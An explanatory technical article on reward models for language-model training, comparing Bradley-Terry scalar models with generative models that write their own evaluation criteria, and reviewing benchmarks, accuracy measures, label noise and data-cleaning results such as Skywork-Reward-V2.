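# Reward models that write their own evaluation criteria, compared with Bradley-Terry reward models

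## What a reward model is and the two ways it can judge an answer

A reward model scores or compares answers to a query as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use its verdicts to train the language models and to pick the best of their answers. The standard design, which gives each answer a single learned number, is called a Bradley-Terry reward model after the formula that links these numbers to human choices. A newer design is a type of generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgement as text. It first writes criteria for the query, then critiques the answers against them, and finally gives a verdict. Papers also call the criteria "principles" or "rubrics".

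### Why open-ended tasks need one

For some tasks, a computer can check a language model's answer automatically and reward the model if it passes. It can run tests on generated code, or compare the last line of a maths solution with the known result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks only work where there are reference answers. Lambert (2025) illustrates this limit in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and compared this task with the question of who is president of the United States. The question has a right answer, but nobody has a rule for deciding which poem is better, though most readers will have an opinion.

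Developers therefore collect these views as preference pairs, each consisting of a query, two answers and a label marking which answer someone preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes both answers and a human labeller marks the better one. Such comparisons are often easier to get than exemplary answers written by experts. A second language model can do the labelling instead, at lower cost. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while labels from a model are consistent but pass that model's biases on to everything trained on them.

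The reward model learns from these pairs and then judges answers that no person has read. Its verdicts have three main uses:

- In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A run can go through thousands of batches of fresh answers, far more than labellers could keep up with.
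- Developers also use reward models to make new preference pairs. They sample several answers from a language model, let the reward model choose a winner and a loser, and train on the result with a method called DPO, explained below.
- In best-of-N selection nobody trains anything. The policy writes N answers, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees the top one.

These uses require different outputs from the reward model. Making a preference pair requires only a ranking of two answers, and best-of-N requires only the correct top answer. Reinforcement learning normally requires a score for every answer, and the size of the score matters because it affects how much the algorithm adjusts the model being trained.

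### One query through both designs

Suppose a user wants a note of at most sixty words asking the upstairs neighbour to stop drumming after ten at night, and adds that the two of them have to stay on good terms. Answer A is 110 words long. It is gracious and praises the neighbour's playing, but it doesn't make the request until the last sentence and doesn't mention a time. Answer B is 45 words long. It says hello, asks for quiet after ten, and offers to talk if that is a problem.

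A Bradley-Terry reward model takes a query and answer A as input and returns a score, say 0.4. For the same query and answer B, it returns 1.6. The scores have no unit, and only the gap between them is meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 predicts that a person would prefer B about 77 times in 100. Engineers build the model by replacing the word-predicting final layer of an ordinary language model with one that outputs a single number. Because the scores are the only output, a reader can't tell whether the length, the missing hour or the tone determined them.

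A criteria-writing reward model receives the query and both answers, then writes the criteria for judging them. The criteria might be that the note stays within sixty words, clearly asks for quiet after ten, and keeps a friendly tone. The model then writes a critique comparing the answers against these criteria. Answer A is warmer, but it exceeds the limit by fifty words and leaves out the hour. Answer B keeps to the limit, names the hour, and is friendly if a little plain. The model scores A 4 and B 8.

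The two designs agree here, but they can disagree. If the criteria had left out the word limit or given tone most of the weight, A could have won with a critique that read just as well. In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that criteria missing an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the feedback is fluent.

Real output looks much the same. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own criteria, with a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same underlying language model. One test query asked for an expansive review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with analogies or metaphors. The Bradley-Terry model scored the first answer 0.4665 and the second 0.3209, which implies only a 54 per cent probability that the first is better. DeepSeek-GRM wrote four criteria: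 depth of the analogies and coverage of the material, weighted at 30 per cent each, and clarity and engagement, at 20 per cent each. In its critique, it judged both answers comprehensive, preferred the analogies in the second, and scored the answers 8 and 9 respectively. The preference label also favoured the second answer.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers chose that case to show the model in a good light, but they also published one where its scores disagreed with the label. A user had complained that a list of "real-time" cryptocurrency prices was wrong. One reply admitted to having no live data and explained where to find it, and the other gave new prices. DeepSeek-GRM gave the first reply a 7 and the second a 5, but the label preferred the second. Many readers would agree with the model. However, its critique also described the new prices as accurate, which the model had no way to check.

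DeepSeek-GRM's prompt supplies four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and asks the model for further criteria specific to the query, with weights. The model sees the answers before it writes its criteria, so the answers can influence them. In *CE-RM* (2026), the model instead writes its criteria from the query alone and then judges every answer by the same list.

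### What comes out, and how many answers go in

The DeepSeek-GRM paper sorts reward models in two ways, one of which is by the form of their output. A scalar model returns only a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and also returns a number, usually from a separate numerical output. A generative model returns only text, from which a simple program extracts the score or choice. Authors draw these boundaries differently. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls scalar models "discriminative" and counts semi-scalar models as a special type of generative model.

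Reward models also differ in their scoring pattern. Pointwise judging gives each answer its own score, whereas pairwise judging picks the better of two answers. These terms describe the model's output, not its training data, so a Bradley-Terry reward model is pointwise even though it learns from pairs. DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise too, but it can read several answers together before scoring them, so an answer's score may depend on the other answers in the group.

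Combining the two distinctions gives six types of judgment. The table gives an example of each, including PairRM, which outputs one number whose sign indicates the better answer; CLoud, which writes a critique and then computes a score from it; and LLM-as-a-judge, which means asking a language model which of two answers is better.

| Output | Judging | Example | Can it rate a single answer? | Does the judgement change when sampled again? |
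|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | Bradley-Terry reward model | Yes | No |
| Scalar | Pairwise | PairRM | No | No |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | CLoud | Yes | The critique does, the number barely |
| Semi-scalar | Pairwise | A judge whose probability for the word naming the winner serves as the score | No | The critique does, the number only a little |
| Generative | Pairwise | LLM-as-a-judge | No | Yes |
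| Generative | Pointwise | DeepSeek-GRM | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows from how the models work. A scalar model always gives the same score for the same input. A language model picks its words at random from a range of likely ones, so a second run can produce different criteria, a different critique and a different verdict. Liu and colleagues show this with a programming query and two candidate solutions, the second of which was correct. In one run, DeepSeek-GRM found a mistake in both and gave each an 8. In two further runs, with the order of the answers reversed, it scored the correct solution 9 against 5 and 10 against 7. Over the three runs, the correct solution received a total of 27 and the other 20.

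This variation is useful when there is enough compute to take many samples, because voting over them gives a finer scale than one run does. A single sample is noisy, though, and might have been the 8–8 tie. Lambert mentions that a common remedy for language-model judges is to switch off the randomness and accept one fixed verdict.

Researchers also disagree about pointwise and pairwise judging. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, defends pairwise judging by arguing that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it to. *CE-RM* lists the dominance of pairwise judging as a limitation of current generative reward models. A practical problem in reinforcement learning is the number of comparisons. If the policy writes eight answers to a query, a pointwise model can return eight scores, while a pairwise model needs 28 comparisons to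 cover every pair.

### Four training terms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually fine-tune a language model this way before any reinforcement learning. For a generative reward model, the examples can be labels alone or full written evaluations.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of outputs for the same query, scores each one, and reinforces those above the group's average while discouraging those below it. The strength of the push on output $i$ is

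$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score; with scores of 3, 4, 8 and 9 the average is 6, so the last two outputs become more likely and the first two less. Older methods train an additional model to estimate what score to expect, and GRPO saves that expense.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs still need labels, which people or a reward model can provide.

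The KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point during reinforcement learning. It takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the usual form, the policy $\pi$ earns for an answer $y$ to a query $x$ not the plain score $r(x,y)$ but

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

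where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason: a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and a policy that wanders far away collects scores that mean little.

A generative reward model is a language model, so developers can apply all four to the reward model as well as to the policy. When the reward model is trained with GRPO, it is typically rewarded only when its verdict matches the preference label. This is outcome-only reinforcement learning, in which the criteria and the critique get no separate reward.

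### Where the advocates part

General accounts differ on whether generative reward models are more accurate than other reward models. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his book that they tend to trail existing reward models on tests designed for reward models. Liu and colleagues find in their survey that they typically beat scalar models with the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several answers. Both claims can be true because only the survey's comparison holds the base model fixed.

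A generative reward model has to learn to write a long text from a training signal about only its last line. *UniCreative* calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preference data a crucial stabiliser for this. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, however, reinforcement learning brought a clear gain even without first training the model on example critiques. It is therefore unsettled how much SFT contributes, and to what.

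A written critique explains a verdict only if the verdict depends on it. This qualifies the claim in *CDRRM* (2026) that evaluation by criteria is transparent and the scalar reward is an opaque black box. Training only on outcomes doesn't ensure that dependence, because it rewards the right choice regardless of the critique's content. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) raises this concern and proposes supervising the evaluation process as well.

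Finally, a Bradley-Terry reward model uses less compute. It reads an answer once, while a model that writes its own criteria generates a page of text, perhaps eight times if its judgments are combined by vote. Liu and colleagues concede that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, and that this limits their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. The extra compute is worthwhile only if it leads to better policies, which higher accuracy on a reward model benchmark does not guarantee.

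## How agreement with human preference labels is measured

Researchers rank reward models mainly by preference accuracy, the share of test comparisons on which the verdict matches a reference label. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write it for $N$ test pairs as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that the label favours, $y_i^{-}$ is the other one, and the bracket counts 1 if the reward model scores $y_i^{+}$ higher and 0 if it doesn't. Only the verdict enters the formula. Researchers examine the criteria with separate tests such as RubricBench, and they use the term rationale consistency for the match between a model's reasons and those of human judges. A high accuracy also leaves open whether the reward model will train a good policy.

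Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on tests that ask for the best of four answers. The second format is harder for competent models too. Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. In a best-of-four test, it has to score the right answer above all three wrong ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed 0.9³ of the time, or 73%. In practice they are correlated, because a right answer that the model underrates tends to score below several wrong ones, so the true figure is between 73% and 90%. A model that scores 80% on best-of-four tests can therefore be better than one that scores 85% on pairs.

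### Ties, answer order and repeated runs

A generative reward model that scores answers out of ten often gives two answers the same score, which a Bradley-Terry model almost never does. The formula above counts every tie as an error. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for ties. The right answer earns half a point if it shares the top rating with one other answer, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if all four tie. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers and picked the first one with the top score, which gives the same result on average. If a model picks the right answer on 70% of pairs, ties on 20% and picks the wrong one on 10%, it scores 70% under the strict rule and 80% with partial credit.

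Ties may also explain some low published scores. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write yes-or-no criteria, then scored each answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it met. With criteria from a single generic evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.3% on a test of answer pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two answers that meet the same criteria get the same total, so the score was probably low because many pairs tied and were counted as errors.

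Language models that compare two answers side by side also tend to favour one position. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. A judge is counted as correct on a pair if it picks the right answer in both runs, or in one run with a tie in the other. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as errors. This measure, called order-consistent accuracy, can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. For example, a judge might recognise the better answer on 60% of pairs and pick the first answer shown on the rest. In a single run with random order it scores 80%, because half of those first-answer picks happen to be right, but its order-consistent accuracy is 60%.

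The chance level also changes, by an amount that depends on the design. A pairwise judge that guesses at random is right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the answers changes nothing, and a model whose scores are unrelated to the labels still gets 50%. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports an order-consistent accuracy of 22.7% for an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge on JudgeBench, which is roughly the level of random guessing.

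A generative model's agreement figure also depends on how many samples are used. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% over four tests without random sampling. It scored 67.9% with a single random sample, 70.6% when the scores from eight samples were summed, and 71.0% with 32. A paper that compares one model's summed scores with another's single sample can therefore report a three-point lead that comes only from the difference in sampling. Scores also vary between training runs. Kawabata and Sugawara trained each of their reward models three times from different random seeds, and the scores on individual tests had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.3 points.

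### What the main tests contain

Some tests record which answer people liked, and others record which answer was correct. The table shows where each one gets its labels.

| Test | Contents | Source of the labels | Main score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | Pairs built around a known difference in quality, with human checks | Average of the section accuracies | 50% |
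| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 queries in six domains, mostly with one right answer in four | Automatic checks, language models or people, depending on the domain | Average of the six domain scores | 25%, except in the Ties domain |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 queries, each with three right and three wrong answers | Code tests, known solutions, human fact-checking, and safe or unsafe behaviour by design | Average accuracy over nine pairings | 50% |
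| RMB | Queries from 49 real-world scenarios | A language model | Accuracy on pairs and on larger sets | 50% on pairs |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs from a public voting site | Votes by 6,120 people | Accuracy, leaving out pairs that people called a tie | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 queries from five existing benchmarks, with 32 answers each | Automatic checks | Accuracy on right-wrong pairs, plus best-of-N scores | 50% on pairs |
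| JudgeBench | 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | Known solutions and code tests | Order-consistent accuracy | 25% for a coin-tossing pairwise judge, 50% for a Bradley-Terry model |
| HelpSteer3 | Pairs on general, technical, coding and multilingual queries | Human annotators | Accuracy on a held-out part | 50% |

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wanted each pair of responses in *RewardBench* to have a reason for its label that anyone could verify, such as a bug in one of two programs. Some of the wrong answers in the hard chat section look polished but answer a slightly different question. The ordinary chat section is much easier because it mostly compares responses from a strong language model with responses from a weak one. Leading reward models already scored 97 to 99% on it in 2024. The original total score also included a fifth section of older human-labelled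 data at half weight. ArmoRM, the top model at the time, scored 89.0 with that section included and 90.8 on a plain average of the other four.

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the queries in RewardBench 2 from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. They adapted the labelling to each domain. A program checks whether responses follow instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on the label, which removed around 30% of the candidates. The researchers checked every maths item by hand. The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. All six domains count equally towards the total,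 whatever their size. One of the 160 instruction-following queries therefore affects the total about three times as much as one of the 495 queries in Focus, the domain that tests whether answers stay on topic.

RM-Bench targets a weakness for length and formatting. In one example, a correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a reward model gave it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but the score only fell to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. To measure this effect, the developers wrote each right and each wrong answer in three styles and compared all nine combinations:

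| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Long | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Long and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard cases, the wrong answer has the more impressive style. A leading 2024 reward model scored about 70% on average but only 46.6% on the hard cases, where it chose the more stylish wrong answer more often than the right one.

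In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two halves. The preference half comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. For the correctness half, they sampled 32 answers per query from one language model, dropped most queries that the model nearly always got right or wrong, and drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each remaining query. JudgeBench similarly pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both from GPT-4o, so the judge can't go by the style of a stronger model. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models initially scored 59 to 64% on JudgeBench.

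RMB covers a broad range of queries, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, highlights its 49 scenarios. Unlike the other benchmarks, though, RMB takes its labels from a language model, so a high score means agreement with that model. The choice of benchmark can change which reward model scores higher. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, a Bradley-Terry reward model scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on the human votes of PPE Preference (68.3% to 64.7%) and on PPE Correctness (66.7% to 59.8%), but lower on RMB (57.9% to 69.0%). Language models may favor similar responses, which would help a generative reward model on RMB, though the experiments don't isolate that effect.

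Human votes can also conflict with correctness. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and finally its style. Voters without the time or knowledge to check a proof may judge it by length or plausibility. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that wordier answers tend to win in Nectar, a preference dataset, but lose in pairs from the correctness half of PPE. A model that has learned to reward length will therefore score well on Nectar and poorly on those PPE pairs.

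### How often people agree, and what that does to the score

Human labels limit the accuracy that any reward model can reach. Lambert and colleagues put this limit at 60 to 70% on two older human-labelled test sets, because annotators disagree with one another. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven people judged 23 pairs, and any two of them chose the same winner 62.1% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary queries, since the researchers picked 21 of the pairs because language models disagreed about them.

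The same seven people agreed 92.3% of the time when asked about single qualities, such as which answer was more specific. They disagreed mostly about how much each quality should count. Language-model judges show the same pattern. On one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 judges found the second plan more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. If a reward model writes weighted criteria, its agreement with human labels therefore depends a good deal on the weights.

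If one does treat the disagreement as noise, its effect on accuracy is easy to work out. Suppose each pair has a truly better answer, a judge finds it 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The judge agrees with the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Its measured accuracy is 74%, and even a perfect judge would score only 80%. In general, a judge with true accuracy $a$ and a share $e$ of flipped labels has a measured accuracy of

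$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If each annotator's label is wrong 20% of the time, two annotators would agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a perfect reward model would agree with the labels 80% of the time. A reward model can therefore match human labels more often than people match each other. The 80% ceiling assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to those in the labels. A reward model that shares the annotators' preference for long answers could exceed this ceiling without judging answers more accurately.

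The highest accuracy on PPE Preference in 2024 was 68.6%, from a combination of several language-model judges. If a quarter of the votes went to the worse answer, this combination would have picked the better answer 87% of the time. The data don't show the actual share, because each pair has only one person's vote.

Some papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

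Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides chose independently, each with its usual frequencies. On pairs in random order without ties, $p_e$ is one half, so kappa is twice the accuracy minus one and adds no information. It becomes informative when one verdict is much more common than the others. If two raters each call 90% of answers acceptable, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa also helps when judges can declare a tie, because the agreement expected by chance then depends on how often they do.

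### How much a few points mean

Every test is a sample, and small tests leave wide margins. For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

and the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about 2.5 points. The true figure plausibly lies anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench the margin is 4.2 points, and on its 42 coding pairs it is 12. The nine pairings of a query in RM-Bench are variations on one answer pair, so they narrow the margin less than nine separate queries would.

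Two models tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely by looking only at the pairs where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose one model gets 820 of 1,000 pairs right and the other gets 800. If they differ on 60 pairs, and the first is right on 40 of them and the second on 20, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If they differ on 200 pairs and split them 110 to 90, chance could easily explain it. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two totals.

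Differences in set-up can change a score by more than the margin of sampling error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, report 85.2% on RewardBench for a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes its own criteria for chat queries. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, reran the model and got 76.8%. They had set aside 100 cases per section to develop their own method, Eval-Skill, and averaged three runs on the rest. The remaining 2,600 or so pairs give a margin of less than two points, so sampling error can't explain a drop of more than eight. A second 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 fell only from 80.1% to 77.5%, so it scored higher than the first in the rerun, reversing the original order.

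Reported scores also differ between papers for models other than RM-R1. Yue and colleagues measured 82.4% on RewardBench for Qwen3-8B, a general language model not trained as a judge, while Kawabata and Sugawara measured 89.1%. Different prompts are one possible cause. When Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 on the same correctness pairs with two prompts, it scored 68% with the one from Arena-Hard, which tells the judge to work out its own answer first, and 59% with the one from AlpacaEval, another benchmark. On human votes, the difference was only two points.

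Such gaps are a reason to trust comparisons that one team ran under one set-up more than tables assembled from several papers. The main table in *RM-R1* mixes the two, because Chen and colleagues reran the openly available competing models and copied the published figures for the rest.

### Saturation and overlap with training data

RewardBench no longer separates the best models well. The strongest scalar reward model in the *RM-R1* comparison had reached 95.1% by 2025. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. Scores on the two tests were also less closely correlated for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they took as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older test. A high RewardBench score can be misleading. In the figures that the DeepSeek-GRM paper collects, the public model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B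 beats GPT-4o on RewardBench, 94.1% to 86.7%, but trails it on PPE Preference, 56.6% to 67.1%.

Training data can overlap with a benchmark unintentionally. RewardBench and RM-Bench both take queries from popular public benchmarks, and developers train on related material. Malik and colleagues therefore checked the RewardBench 2 queries against twenty widely used evaluations, but RewardBench 2 is now public too. Frick and colleagues suggest collecting new votes from time to time, which is possible for PPE Preference because the website that collects them is still running.

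Agreement can also rise when a method is tuned on other items from the same test. Yue and colleagues used 100 labelled cases from each domain of RewardBench 2 to write standing instructions for the judge, then tested it on the remaining cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score, excluding the Ties domain, rose from 68.3% to 86.8%, and its safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. Much of the safety gain probably comes from learning which requests the test's creators think a chatbot should refuse, a matter on which developers differ. Cao and colleagues obtained a smaller gain of the same kind by leaving 21 language-model judges unchanged and adjusting only how much each quality counted, separately for each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

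Cao and colleagues' September 2026 paper also reports some of the newest scores for individual judges. Before any adjustment, the language model Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% on pairs from JudgeBench, 94.4% on pairs from RewardBench 2 and 83.6% on pairs from RM-Bench. The RewardBench 2 score can't be compared with the 84.1% that topped the original ranking in 2025, because that ranking used a best-of-four format instead of pairs. Even so, there is little room for improvement on the first two tests.

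Kimi-K3 scored 59.0% on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes on expert-level questions. Noisy votes must account for part of the shortfall, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. If Kimi-K3 always found the better answer, 41% of the votes would have to favor the worse one, and two voters judging the same pair of answers would agree only 52% of the time.

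## The case for a single learned score: Bradley-Terry reward models

Two people shown the same pair of answers often disagree, so a model of human preference has to predict probabilities. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for this in 1952. They gave every item a positive strength and set the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of the two strengths added together. Reward models write the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score of an answer, which allows scores to be negative:

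$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$$

The middle step divides top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 0.5.

### From preference labels to scores

Training adjusts the model until the collected labels become as probable as possible. For a query $x$ where the annotator preferred answer $y^{+}$ to answer $y^{-}$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

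$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\right)$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives A a probability of 0.82. If the label favours A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If it favours B, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70. The gradient with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ shows what happens next:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma\left(r(x, y^{-}) - r(x, y^{+})\right)\left(\nabla_\theta r(x, y^{+}) - \nabla_\theta r(x, y^{-})\right)$$

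A gradient descent step raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other. The factor in front of the gradient is the probability that the model gave to the answer the label rejected. In the example, this is 0.18 when the label agrees with the model's prediction and 0.82 when it doesn't, so the unexpected label produces a gradient about four and a half times as large.

When many annotators label the same pair, training moves the two scores toward a gap that matches the share who chose each response. If 70% choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the chosen response, so the model can learn how often people disagree only from similar pairs with conflicting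 labels.

Adding a constant to every score for a query doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's predictions, which depend only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability, loss and gradient as 2.0 and 0.5. The training data therefore don't determine where zero lies for a given query, so a poem that scores 1.6 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 0.4. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares answers to one query, or GRPO, which removes the constant by subtracting the group's average. But a rule such as "discard every answer below 1.0" has no firm basis.

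The layer that replaces the word-predicting one takes the hidden state of the layer below, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed from the query and answer together. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*). Each token's hidden state can draw only on the text up to that point, so developers usually use the last token's, which can draw on the whole query and answer. The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned from ordinary text. During training, the same network scores the two answers separately, and only the loss combines the two scores.

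A Bradley-Terry model scores a text in one pass, without generating text first. It gives the same text the same score every time, and the scores are fine-grained enough that ties almost never happen. It can be trained on any preference pair, without a model critique or a rating out of ten. Advocates add that the accuracy of older Bradley-Terry models understates what the design can do, because the labels were poor.

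### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the effect of better labels

The main evidence for that last claim comes from the developer Skywork AI. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of these pairs.

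They cleaned fewer than a million pairs with human help. For each pair, language models first listed the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators then used these notes to judge some of the pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before calling it correct. The team trained a reward model, found human-checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each. Several language models labelled these, with comparable human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated the cycle eight times. Fewer than 20 annotators did the work over about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 US cents per pair.

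Cleaning the remaining tens of millions of pairs was fully automated. Labels were kept if they matched the predictions of the best reward model so far, and language models judged the others again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further, leaving about 26 million pairs.

The table compares three of the resulting models with the best earlier open scalar model and two generative models. J1 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it judges.

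| Reward model | Output | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | Scalar | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
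| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative | 92.9 | – | – | – | 73.0 | 79.1 | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | Generative | 93.3 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averages 85.8%, twelve points above the previous leading scalar model, which has 70 billion parameters. An experimental version, which was also trained on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averages 88.6%. Comparisons that leave these models out, such as the one in *RM-R1*, first published two months earlier, make the scalar design look weaker than it is.

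The gaps between these models and the generative models are inexact. Liu and colleagues took the scores of RM-R1 and J1 from those models' own papers, which explains the missing entries. JudgeBench's order-consistent scoring is also stricter for pairwise judges than for Bradley-Terry models. The base model also matters a great deal. The Qwen3-8B version, trained on the same 26 million pairs, averages 79.3%, six and a half points below the Llama version of the same size.

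With so much public training data, some of it could overlap with the tests. The team removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test query, and a stricter check afterwards found no leaks. It is harder to rule out that a model scores well because it has learned the preferences of the people who use the site a test is drawn from. When the researchers trained a reward model only on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site behind PPE Preference, it scored 69.4% on that test but 52.2% on RewardBench 2. On a private set of human judgements, the Llama version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

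Label quality accounts for most of the improvement. On an earlier 16-million-pair version of the data, the team compared the average scores reached after eight rounds of cleaning:

| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and wrong labels reversed | 83.0 |

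Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs produced almost no gain, but 290,000 cleaned pairs, under 2% of the collection, were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

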